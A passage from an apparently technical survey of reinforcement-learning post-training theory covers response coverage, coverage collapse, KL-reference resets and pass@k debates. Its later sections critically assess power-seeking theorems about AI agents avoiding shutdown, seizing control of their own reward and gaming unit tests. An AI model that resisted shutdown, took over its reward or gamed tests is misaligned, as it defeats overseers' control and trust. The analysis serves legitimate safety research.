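where $\mathcal Y^*_x$ is the set of optimal responses to prompt $x$. This is the expected number of samples needed to produce an optimal response, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. Hard prompts dominate the average. If a model answers half its prompts optimally 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51, even though a quarter of its answers are optimal. A single prompt that it can never answer optimally makes the coverage infinite.

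Coverage limits how well one can do without training. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The probability that none of them is optimal is at most $C_{\text{base}}/N$. In the example, with 500 samples, this bound is about 10%, while the true probability is 0.3%.

Policy gradient needs good samples too. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the REINFORCE estimate multiplies every incorrect sample by zero, so a batch without a correct answer leaves the policy unchanged. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used relative of PPO, subtracts the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. When all of those answers are wrong, the average is also 0, so the reward still contributes nothing to the gradient. Suppose a batch contains 128 prompts with 8 answers each. If each answer has a one in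 a thousand chance of being correct, about 64% of batches contain at least one correct answer. If the chance is one in a million, about 0.1% do.

Best-of-N always samples from the base model, but policy gradient samples from the policy it is training. A base model with good coverage therefore guarantees a useful signal only at the start of training.

### Coverage collapse

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that coverage can get much worse while the expected reward rises. The proof uses a single prompt with one response of reward 1, a second of reward $1-3\epsilon$, and about $1/\epsilon$ others of reward 0. The base model gives the best response a probability of 1/6 and the second 1/3, and the others share the remaining 1/2. Its coverage is therefore 6, and 38 samples have a more than 99.9% chance of including the best response. The learner uses exact gradients and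 a separate logit for each response, so neither noise nor shared parameters can cause the failure.

The best response loses probability for the same reason as the best arm in the three-armed bandit, but here one can calculate how far it falls. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the two good responses have nearly equal advantages at first, so their logits rise at rates proportional to their probabilities, and the second response's lead compounds. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the exponentials of the two logits, scaled to start at 1 and 2. During this phase, $1/w_1-1/w_2$ stays close to 1/2, so $w_1$ cannot rise much above 2 however large $w_2$ becomes. Each worthless response is so rare that its logit hardly changes. The best response's probability can therefore rise only from 1/3 of the worthless responses' total to about 2/3.

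By the time the worthless responses have a total probability of 0.001, the best response has a probability of about 0.0007. Coverage has risen from 6 to about 1,500, and the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.996. As in the bandit, the best response recovers slowly from such a low probability.

The theorem also allows a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is common in practice. The learner then maximizes

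$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. For any $\eta$ and any step size $\alpha\le1/5$, a learner that becomes and stays ε-optimal needs at least

$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\epsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\epsilon}$$

steps. With $\alpha=1/5$, this is about 680 steps for $\epsilon=0.001$ and about $6\times10^{10}$ for $\epsilon=0.0001$. Without the penalty the exponent grows like $1/\epsilon$, and the bound for $\epsilon=0.001$ is already above $10^{25}$. The penalty therefore helps, but the time remains exponential in $1/\sqrt\epsilon$.

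A fixed penalty fails because it must be weak for the policy that maximizes the penalized objective to earn close to the maximum reward. That policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{\eta r}$. With $\eta=1$, its expected reward in the example is only about 0.73. To come within 0.001 of the maximum, it must make the best response at least twice as likely as the second, which requires $\eta$ of at least $\ln4/(3\epsilon)\approx462$. With a penalty this weak, a response whose probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original value gains only $\ln(1000)/462\approx0.015$ in effective reward, and the gradient multiplies this gain by the response's tiny probability.

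The exponential time in this construction is spent getting from a nearly optimal response to the optimal one. A policy that always gives the second response is only $3\epsilon$ short of the maximum, so the delay does not matter to a developer who would accept a reward of 0.997. Because the construction is so simple, the paper predicts that coverage collapse also occurs in practical training, but the theorem does not establish how often.

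### Resetting the reference

The remedy in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* is to keep the penalty strong and move the policy to which it refers. Training proceeds in rounds. Each round starts by making the current policy $\pi_t$ the new reference, then takes gradient steps on the reward minus a KL penalty toward $\pi_t$. The target of the round is

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t\,e^{\eta r},$$

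which is a mirror-descent step. If every round hits its target exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{t\eta r}$, and its shortfall is at most

$$\frac{\log C_{\text{base}}}{\eta t}.$$

The bound follows from a comparison:

1. The policy after $t$ rounds also maximizes expected reward minus $\frac{1}{t\eta}$ times the KL divergence from the base model.
2. Compare it with the base model restricted to its optimal responses. This policy has the maximum reward, and its divergence from the base model is the average of $\log\big(1/\pi_{\text{base}}(\mathcal Y^*_x|x)\big)$, which is at most $\log C_{\text{base}}$.
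3. The maximizer must do at least as well on the penalized objective, so its reward is at most $\log C_{\text{base}}/(t\eta)$ below the maximum.

By the same formula, 462 exact rounds with $\eta=1$ end at the same policy as a single exact round with $\eta=462$, so resets change only the intermediate policies. With resets, every exact round makes optimal responses more likely, so the learner keeps sampling them.

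The bound on the number of exact rounds grows only logarithmically with $C_{\text{base}}$. With $\eta=1$ and a target of 0.01, 461 rounds are enough when $C_{\text{base}}$ is 100, and three times as many are enough when it is one million. As with exact NPG, these are updates computed with the reward of every response already known. If those rewards have to be found by sampling, the number of samples needed is proportional to $C_{\text{base}}$ itself.

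Real rounds only approximate their targets. The paper proves that the last policy still has a shortfall of at most $\log(2C_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$ after $T$ rounds if the KL divergence from each round's result to its target is at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,C_{\text{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}.$$

For most prompts, every policy along the way then gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does. With a coverage of 100, $\eta=1$ and a target of 0.1, 53 rounds are enough, but each round must come within about $10^{-8}$ of its own target. According to the paper, practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round.

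A simulation with exact gradients suggests that rounds need not be so precise. The two good responses had rewards of 1 and 0.8, 100 others had a reward of 0, and the best response started with a probability of 1/16. Training first reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps with a fixed reference, 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps, and 520 steps when it was reset every 10.

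Some developers were already resetting the reference periodically, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in ProRL, a training method from 2025. The ProRL paper reports that the KL penalty for diverging from a fixed reference can come to dominate the objective and slow the updates. Other successful methods, such as DAPO, use no KL penalty, so resets are not necessary for training to improve a model.

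### Guarantees for versions of PPO and GRPO

To turn this scheme into a complete algorithm, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* analyzes a simplified PPO without clipping. In each round, it draws one batch from the current policy, reuses it for many gradient steps on the penalized reward, and resets the reference. The policy is log-linear, with $d$ features for each complete response, and the reward must be a linear function of the same features. Let $B$ be the largest length of a feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector. With $\eta=1/B$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm reaches an ε-optimal policy with high probability using

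$$\frac{C_{\text{base}}B^3}{\epsilon^3}\ \text{gradient steps}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{C_{\text{base}}B^3d}{\epsilon^3}\ \text{samples}.$$

For a coverage of 100, $B=1$, 1,000 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about $10^5$ steps and $10^8$ samples. The strong penalty makes this possible because it limits the ratio between a round's target and the current policy to $e^4\approx55$. A response with high probability under the target therefore cannot become extremely rare during the round, so a small gradient again implies a small shortfall.

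In PPO-Lite, the version with clipping, clipping limits how much a single sample with a large probability ratio can affect the estimated objective, so the number of samples needed does not depend on how large those ratios become. The guarantee still relies on the KL penalty, and whether clipping alone can preserve coverage remains open. For rewards between $-R$ and $R$, the theorem permits ratios from $e^{-2\eta R}$ to $e^{2\eta R}$. With $\eta=1/R$, this range is 0.14 to 7.4, far wider than the 0.8 to 1.2 of a typical PPO setting. Narrowing it to about 0.82 to 1.22 requires a penalty ten times as strong and ten times as many rounds. The theorem also assumes that some procedure nearly maximizes the clipped objective in every round, but does not show that gradient steps do so.

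Like GRPO, these algorithms reuse a batch and have a similar penalty, but they use raw rewards, whereas GRPO compares answers within a group. The match is closer for the method behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models. In each round, this method fits the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old policies to $\eta$ times the reward minus its average. It takes on the order of $C_{\text{base}}^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\epsilon^{7/2}$ steps, or about a million in the same example. Subtracting the average makes the objective convex but shifts its optimum slightly, so a stronger penalty is needed to keep the shift small.

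Fixed features are the main limitation, as in the earlier results for log-linear policies. Sharp changes in reward are also a problem, as they were for wide networks. Suppose a correct proof has a reward of 1, a copy with one wrong symbol has a reward of 0, and their feature vectors are only 0.01 apart. If the longest feature vector has length 1, then $B$ is at least 100, and the number of steps rises from $10^5$ to at least $10^{11}$. The theorems also treat each response as a single action and do not cover agents that interact with an environment over several rounds.

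### The base-model barrier

Coverage-preserving algorithms still need a base model with good coverage. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study what happens when the base model's coverage is poor. In their setting, a response has $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, and each prompt has exactly one correct response. The features are again fixed, but the model now chooses one token at a time. They assume a margin $\gamma$, meaning that under some weight vector of length 1, the correct next token scores at least $\gamma$ higher than any other whenever the earlier tokens are correct. Feature vectors have length at most 1.

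An outcome reward scores only the finished response, with 1 for the correct one and 0 for all others. Each training step first samples the current policy. If that answer is wrong, the learner draws further answers, half of them from the base model and half uniformly at random, until it finds the correct one or reaches a limit. It then makes the correct answer more likely. On prompts where the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$, the number of reward queries needed for an expected error of $\epsilon$ is of order

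$$\frac{1/\alpha+1/\epsilon}{\gamma^2},$$

apart from logarithms. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

Coverage cannot collapse in the way described above, because the learner keeps drawing answers from the base model and no other response is nearly as good as the correct one. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also analyze learners that sample only from the policy being trained, as standard PPO and GRPO do, and find similar behavior at a slower rate.

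If $\alpha=0.01$, it takes 100 samples on average to find a correct response. If the model samples 20 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, it takes $50{,}000^{20}\approx10^{94}$ samples. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula gives about 20,000 queries in the first case and $10^{96}$ in the second.

The amount of training needed for a whole set of prompts depends on the hardest ones that the learner must get right. Suppose the base model has a likelihood of at least 0.01 on 97% of prompts and does no better than guessing on the other 3%. Reaching an expected error of 4% then takes little training, because the learner can fail on all the hard prompts. Reaching 2% requires solving some of them, and the bound on training jumps to the amount needed by guessing. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier.

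More pretraining can overcome the barrier, but in the worst case it leaves little for reward training to improve. Pretraining can require on the order of $1/(\gamma^2\epsilon)$ labeled examples to produce a model that does better than guessing on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. With about that many examples, supervised training alone already achieves an error of about $\epsilon$.

This result concerns the hardest problems that satisfy the assumptions. Real prompts often share skills, so practice on easy ones may raise the probability of solving hard ones. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* cites 2026 proofs that, in other models of reasoning, a staged curriculum can reduce the resources needed for training from exponential to polynomial, and that mixing easy and hard tasks can let training progress from the easy tasks to the hard ones.

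### Rewards for each step

A process reward scores partial responses. In the analysis of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the learner can check after every token whether the response so far is correct, so it can find the right tokens one at a time. Guessing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 then takes about 20 × 50,000 = 1 million attempts. The base model only has to give each correct token a reasonable probability given the correct tokens before it. The table compares the orders of magnitude for 20 tokens, with $\gamma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

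| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole response | Queries with an outcome reward | Queries with a process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.01 | $2\times10^4$ | $10^4$ |
| 0.1 | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{22}$ | $3\times10^4$ |
| 1/50,000 | $10^{-94}$ | $10^{96}$ | $10^8$ |

Process rewards help most in the case in the middle row, where the base model has a fair chance of getting each step right but almost no chance of completing all 20.

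A synthetic experiment from the same paper compared outcome rewards with process rewards. The prompts came from 32 clusters, and the responses had 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. After pretraining, the likelihood of the correct response was below $10^{-12}$ at the centers of four clusters. Training with outcome rewards for 4,000 steps, with 1,024 samples per step, did not improve the likelihood at any of these four centers, while process rewards raised their average likelihood. The outcome-reward result is expected with about 4 million samples and a success rate below one in a trillion.

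The theory makes the strong assumption that the process reward is always right. A mathematical problem usually has many valid solutions, and a promising first half may still lead to a wrong answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate process reward efficiently.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Experiments on language models address the related question of whether reward training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. They often measure it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, which equals the expected reward when correct answers earn 1.

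Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve every problem with probability 2% and, after training, solve 60% of the problems with probability 90% and the rest with probability 0.001%. Pass@1 would rise from 2% to 54%, but pass@256 would fall from 99% to about 60%, and response coverage would worsen from 50 to about 40,000.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after training with automatically checked rewards. The trained models were better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points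 ahead at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

Several further tests support the sharpening interpretation:

- During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.
- Answers from a trained model were ones that its base model already found likely, although this test used only two problems.
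- Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on one update rule.
- Distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve. The small models were therefore able to learn more than reward training had taught them.

Yue and colleagues found that adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. A fixed penalty thus failed to preserve coverage here, as the theorem shows can happen. But they report only one penalty strength, and the theorem's mechanism does not explain why the penalty lowered pass@128.

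Other researchers also favor the sharpening explanation. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite a 2026 paper by Karan and Du in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, without reward training, matched or outperformed reward training. Their own comparison of Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems also supports this explanation. On most problems, the post-trained model was more likely to succeed, but on the hardest ones neither model succeeded in 64 attempts. The comparison covers all of Qwen3-8B's post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of reward training.

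Wen and colleagues, however, argued in 2026 that outcome rewards can improve a base model's reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title, at least for training that follows a curriculum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* cites ProRL and a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues, on learning new skills by combining old ones, as work on when training does more than amplify existing behavior. These claims are compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, who studied particular training runs and left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. A method that preserves coverage or builds up from easier tasks could also behave differently.

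### What pass@k can show

A softmax policy gives every possible response a positive probability, so any base model can solve any problem that has an answer, given enough samples. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of samples $k$, such as 128 or 1,024. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends partly on the chosen $k$. Suppose a problem requires ten steps and a base model gets each right with probability 0.1. It solves the problem on average once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. The base model could already perform each step, but in practice it could not have solved the whole problem.

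Failure at a given $k$ also does little to rule out a small probability of success. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Such a model may still have enough coverage for a long training run.

Success at large $k$ can come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The curves also crossed on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing.

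Pass@1 on the training problems is more informative about optimality than the dispute about new abilities. Each problem has a known correct answer, so an optimal policy would score 100%. The 7-billion-parameter model in the run described above finished at 42.5%, which is 57.5 points short of optimal. On new problems of the same kind, the models trained with each of the six algorithms had a final pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. These models had therefore not learned to reliably give even the correct answers that their base model could find in 256 attempts.

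## From optimal policies to predictions about trained systems

Optimal-policy incentive analysis infers what a system will tend to do from what an optimal policy for its reward would do. In the best-known example, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. Whether the result predicts anything about trained systems depends on several further premises, and the convergence theorems are relevant to only some of them.

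### The power-seeking theorem

The theorem starts from an MDP with finitely many states and no reward function, and compares the policies that are optimal under different rewards. A policy is optimal here if it has the highest average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Rewards collected on the way to the states where the agent ends up don't affect this average.

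For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or walk into a corridor that leads to three rooms. It can stay forever in the shutdown state or in any room, but it must leave the start and the corridor. Each of the six states has a different reward. An optimal policy goes to whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. There are 720 ways to assign the rewards to the states. The shutdown state has the highest reward of the four in 180 of these assignments, and a room does in the other 540. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal in three quarters of the assignments, whatever the six rewards are.

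The theorem generalizes this count. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of long-run behaviors, each described by the share of time the agent spends in each state. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every behavior in $A$ into one in $B$, so that $B$ contains a copy of $A$. Suppose also that these behaviors share no states with any other long-run behavior that could be uniquely best. Write $\mathcal O(R)$ for the set of reward functions that result from rearranging the values of $R$ among the states. Then for every reward function $R$,

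$$\#\{R'\in\mathcal O(R): B\text{ beats }A\}\;\ge\;\#\{R'\in\mathcal O(R): A\text{ beats }B\},$$

where "$B$ beats $A$" means that $B$ contains an optimal behavior and $A$ does not. In the example, $A$ contains only shutdown and $B$ contains the three rooms. Turner and colleagues also apply the theorem to a position in the video game Pac-Man in which going left means immediate death. Death leads to a single final state and survival to thousands, so most reward functions make it optimal to go right.

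"Most" here refers to the rearrangements of a reward function $R$, each given equal weight. The inequality holds for every $R$, but developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. Someone who wants the agent to shut down can pick one of the 180 arrangements that make shutdown optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. We therefore have to examine a particular agent's reward function to predict what that agent would do at the optimum.

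The paper defines the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best value an agent can obtain from there, excluding the reward of the state itself. Seeking power in this sense is not necessarily optimal. In one counterexample, one action gives access to three final states, while another gives access to only two of them but by a shorter route. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the highest of three averages 3/4 and the highest of two averages 2/3, so the first action seeks more power. With a discount factor close to 1, however, the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it takes longer to reach the two shared states and so is best only when the third has the highest reward.

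### The premises of a prediction

Suppose that a system's reward function does make it optimal to resist shutdown. To conclude that the trained system will resist shutdown, one also needs these premises:

1. Training climbs the objective that the analysis studies.
2. The climb ends at or near the highest point.
3. Every policy with near-optimal reward behaves in the predicted way.
4. The behavior persists in situations that did not occur in training.

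Turner and colleagues write that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, although they expect the main conclusions to generalize.

### Which objective training climbs

Two training methods can use the same loss and still climb different objectives. Suppose that an event becomes more likely when people expect it, so that its probability is $0.2+0.4p$ if the published forecast is $p$. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between $p$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is

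$$(0.2+0.4p)(1-p)^2+(0.8-0.4p)\,p^2=0.2+0.2p^2.$$

The best forecast is therefore $p=0$, even though the event then happens 20% of the time. A low forecast makes the event rarer and so easier to predict, which more than makes up for the forecast being wrong.

A forecaster who repeatedly refits to observed outcomes never finds this forecast. If the first forecast is 0.5, the event happens 40% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.4, then 0.36, then 0.344. The sequence converges to 1/3, where the forecast equals the event's frequency. Gradient descent that treats the outcomes as given also converges there, because its gradient, $2(p-(0.2+0.4p))$, is zero at $p=1/3$. The derivative of the full expected loss is $0.4p$, which is zero only at $p=0$.

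*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a forecast like 1/3 performatively stable, because it minimizes the loss on the outcomes it brings about. A performatively optimal forecast minimizes the loss when its influence on the outcomes is counted too. In the paper's example of a biased coin, the optimal forecast can be too extreme instead of too low. With one choice of constants, the stable forecast for heads is 75%, which is accurate, and the optimal one is 83%, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time.

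According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), refitting the model converges to a unique stable point if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and the model influences outcomes weakly enough. With squared error, the last condition requires the event's probability to change by less than the forecast does. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves a similar local result for gradient steps that hold the outcome distribution fixed.

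Perdomo and colleagues also give conditions under which stable and optimal points are close together, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable point has the highest possible loss. The same can happen with forecasts. If an event has probability $0.1+0.8p$ when the forecast is $p$, the expected squared loss is $0.1+0.6p(1-p)$. Refitting converges to $p=1/2$, where the loss is 0.25, the maximum. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would both have a loss of 0.1, the minimum.

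Policy gradient climbs the full objective in this example. Take a bandit whose arms are the forecasts 0, 1/3 and 1, with the negative loss as the reward. The expected losses are 0.2, 0.222 and 0.4, so softmax gradient ascent converges to the forecast of 0. Analyzing the optimal forecast would therefore let us predict what this learner does, but not what the refitted forecaster does. For the same reason, we cannot infer that a language model pretrained to predict a fixed body of text will try to make the world more predictable. Its predictions don't affect that text, so this training gives it no credit for making the text easier to predict.

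The training objective can also differ from the one in an incentive theorem. The main theorem of Turner and colleagues is about average reward, while training usually discounts future reward. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever, and a room 100 steps away gives 1 per step forever, with no reward on the way. The room has the higher average reward. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is about 59 for shutdown and 37 for the room, so shutdown is optimal. Turner and colleagues also prove a result for every discount factor, but it requires symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy.

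A policy-gradient update credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. If an action earns a reward of 1 now but reduces reward in the next episode by 2, training makes it more likely. Likewise, an agent receives no credit for staying switched on after its episode ends, so an argument that it would stay on to collect later rewards relies on an objective other than the one it was trained on.

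A KL penalty toward the base model also changes the objective, making the optimal policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{\eta r}$. Suppose one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another but is a million times less likely under the base model. With $\eta=10$, the higher-reward response is still about 370,000 times less likely under the optimal policy. A perfectly trained model would almost never give that response, even though someone analyzing reward alone would predict it.

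### Whether training reaches the optimum

The convergence theorems do not establish the second premise for large transformers, because these models violate several of the theorems' assumptions. Measured policies also often fall well short of the optimum.

Sampling is a particular problem for predictions about power, because training can reinforce an elaborate strategy only after it has occurred by chance. Suppose that resisting shutdown takes 30 specific steps, and that the policy takes each with probability 0.1. The chance that the full sequence occurs at least once in a billion episodes is about $10^{-21}$. If a more capable starting model takes each step with probability 0.9, the sequence occurs in about 4% of episodes.

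This also affects the argument that a reward-maximizing learner must eventually seize control of its own reward. If an agent could get the maximum reward by taking over the computer that calculates it, an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy would have to find this strategy. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking paper, later objected that such convergence proofs rely on exploration that no real agent carries out, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The objection is sound for training runs of realistic length, but it does not apply to strategies that the agent is already likely to try.

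### What near-optimal reward implies about behavior

Suppose that training does produce an ε-optimal policy. How far its behavior can differ from optimal follows from the performance difference lemma. Applied to the trained policy $\pi$ and an optimal policy, it gives

$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\rho(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\big(V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\big).$$

No term is negative, because no action is worth more than $V^*(s)$. The terms for any one state therefore cannot exceed the total shortfall. Suppose that $a^*$ is the only optimal action in state $s$, and let $\Delta$ be the least loss from any other action there. Writing $d(s)$ for the trained policy's share of discounted time in $s$, we get

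$$d(s)\,\big(1-\pi(a^*|s)\big)\,\Delta\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon.$$

Dividing $d(s)$ by $1-\gamma$ gives the expected discounted number of visits to the state. That number, times the probability of a different action, times the loss from that action, cannot exceed $\epsilon$.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=1$ and $d(s)=0.01$, the expected number of visits is 1. If every other action loses at least 5, the policy must choose $a^*$ at least 80% of the time, but if the best alternative loses only 0.5, the policy may never choose $a^*$. No better bound follows from $\epsilon$ alone, because a policy that deviates only in this state, always to the best alternative, has exactly the shortfall in the formula.

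The bound can be more useful for predictions about a group of actions, and many predictions are of this kind. There may be many ways of avoiding shutdown with almost equal value, so near-optimality doesn't determine which one the agent will choose. But if the value of shutdown is at least $\Delta$ below that of the best of them, the same derivation shows that the probability of shutdown is at most $(1-\gamma)\epsilon/(d(s)\Delta)$.

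This lets us calculate how much of the power-seeking result still holds when the policy is only ε-optimal. Suppose the agent chooses between shutdown and three rooms at the start of every episode, then stays there forever. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 75%. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, the loss from shutdown must be at least 5 to guarantee that the agent avoids it at least 80% of the time. The best room's reward must then be at least 0.05 higher per step than shutdown's, which happens with probability of about 70%. So weakening optimality to ε-optimality changes little in this case.

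The result is very different if the decision is rare. Suppose the agent faces it in one episode in 100. The expected number of visits is then 0.01, so the bound rules out a behavior only if its loss exceeds 100. The largest possible loss is 99, so an agent that always shuts down can be ε-optimal under every such reward function. The rarer the shutdown command is in training, the less the total reward constrains how the agent responds to it.

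The bound also shows why we cannot tell from a high test score how a system earned it. Consider a programming task that gives a reward of 1 if the code passes a fixed set of tests. Code that solves the problem and code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers both earn 1, so an optimal policy can write either. If the second kind passes slightly more often, only that kind is optimal, but a policy that writes the first kind may still be ε-optimal. A model that exploits the tests has found one way to raise the measured score, but this does not show that it has reached the optimum or that it would pursue scores in other settings.

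### Whether optimal policies are worth studying

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected early to the whole approach. He argued that an optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need unlimited computing power. He therefore considered learned skill a different phenomenon, and thought a model of optimal policies might mislead people about it rather than usefully approximate it. He also said that neural networks might learn a range of goals that looks nothing like the range of possible reward functions.

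Turner first defended studying optimal behavior as an easier problem to start with, as a physicist might start with a frictionless surface. He argued that if a safety proposal fails at the optimum, its supporters should explain why realistic training would avoid the failure. He later agreed with Ngo that the focus on optimal policies had been a mistake, though he still thought the theorems were informative about agents that plan with internal goals.

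The initial defense is reasonable if the optimum is used as a test case. If the optimum is harmful, the proposal works only if training doesn't reach it or something else prevents the harm. But the test doesn't show how likely the harm is, and a proposal with a harmless optimum can still fail if training produces a different policy.

Some predictions also seem possible without knowing the exact policy. We can be confident that a chess champion will not let a beginner checkmate them in two moves, even if we cannot predict the champion's opening. The bound on ε-optimal policies supports this kind of reasoning when the mistake would lose a lot of reward and the situation is common. In rare situations, even a superhuman player can blunder, as KataGo did.

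### Tendencies without optimality

Another response is to replace optimality with a weaker property. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probabilities of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if some fixed rearrangement turns every parameter that favors $A$ into one that favors $B$. If $n$ rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter, then among the rearrangements of any parameter, at least $n$ times as many favor $B$ as favor $A$.

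They illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that can end with death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and a fruit has the highest value in four of them. An agent that maximizes value is retargetable from death to fruit, because when death is best, swapping its value with either fruit's makes the agent choose that fruit. An agent that always chooses death regardless of the values is not retargetable. An agent that picks an outcome at random is trivially retargetable, because it ends with a fruit two thirds of the time.

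The random agent here chooses a random outcome and then plays well enough to reach it. An agent that presses random buttons would probably die early, so the result doesn't apply to every form of random behavior.

The property also covers some learners that can fail to find the best action. Turner and Tadepalli analyze a bandit learner that explores at random for a fixed number of trials and then chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, so it may never try the best one. For any one of five actions, the reward assignments that make the learner favor the other four outnumber those that make it favor that one by at least four to one.

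The prediction depends on what the rearrangement changes. Suppose an agent can climb down a ladder or take one of four other actions, all of which lead to its death. If its training procedure is retargetable over single actions, most parameters lead it to take one of the other four, and it dies. If the procedure is retargetable over final outcomes, most parameters lead it to climb down, because more outcomes are available to a living agent. Applying the theorem to a trained system therefore requires showing which kind of retargetability its training has.

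Turner and Tadepalli consider rewarding an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are hard to find, for the items it holds at the end of an episode. DQN doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room under any of these rewards, so changing them can't retarget it to the rest of the game. An algorithm that explores further might stay in the first room because a key there has a higher reward than a sword elsewhere. Swapping the two rewards would then make it leave. From examples like this, Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable and therefore show stronger tendencies to seek power.

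This avoids the objection that no real system is optimal, but not the problem of coverage. Suppose a language model gives one response with probability 0.5 and another with probability $10^{-30}$. If only the first is rewarded, training makes it more common. If we swap the rewards, the model will practically never sample the rewarded response, so training cannot switch to it. The training process is not retargetable between these two responses, although the optimal policy is. For large systems, we should therefore measure retargetability by training with different rewards and comparing the results.

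Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a procedure converges to a retargetable one as training continues, then under mild conditions it shows the same tendencies after some finite time. They do not prove this or bound the time. The theorem counts parameters the same way as the original, so it still does not give the probability that developers will choose a reward that leads to power-seeking.

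### Behavior in new situations

The bound on ε-optimal policies contains $d(s)$, the share of time that the trained policy spends in state $s$. If a state never occurs in training, $d(s)$ is zero and the bound allows any behavior there. Training can still change a neural network's policy in that state a lot, because the network uses the same weights for all states, but the training reward does not determine how the policy changes there.

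*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) describes an example from the video game CoinRun, in which agents were trained with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the end. Both behaviors had earned the same reward in training, so no analysis of that reward could have predicted which one the agents would follow when the coin was moved.

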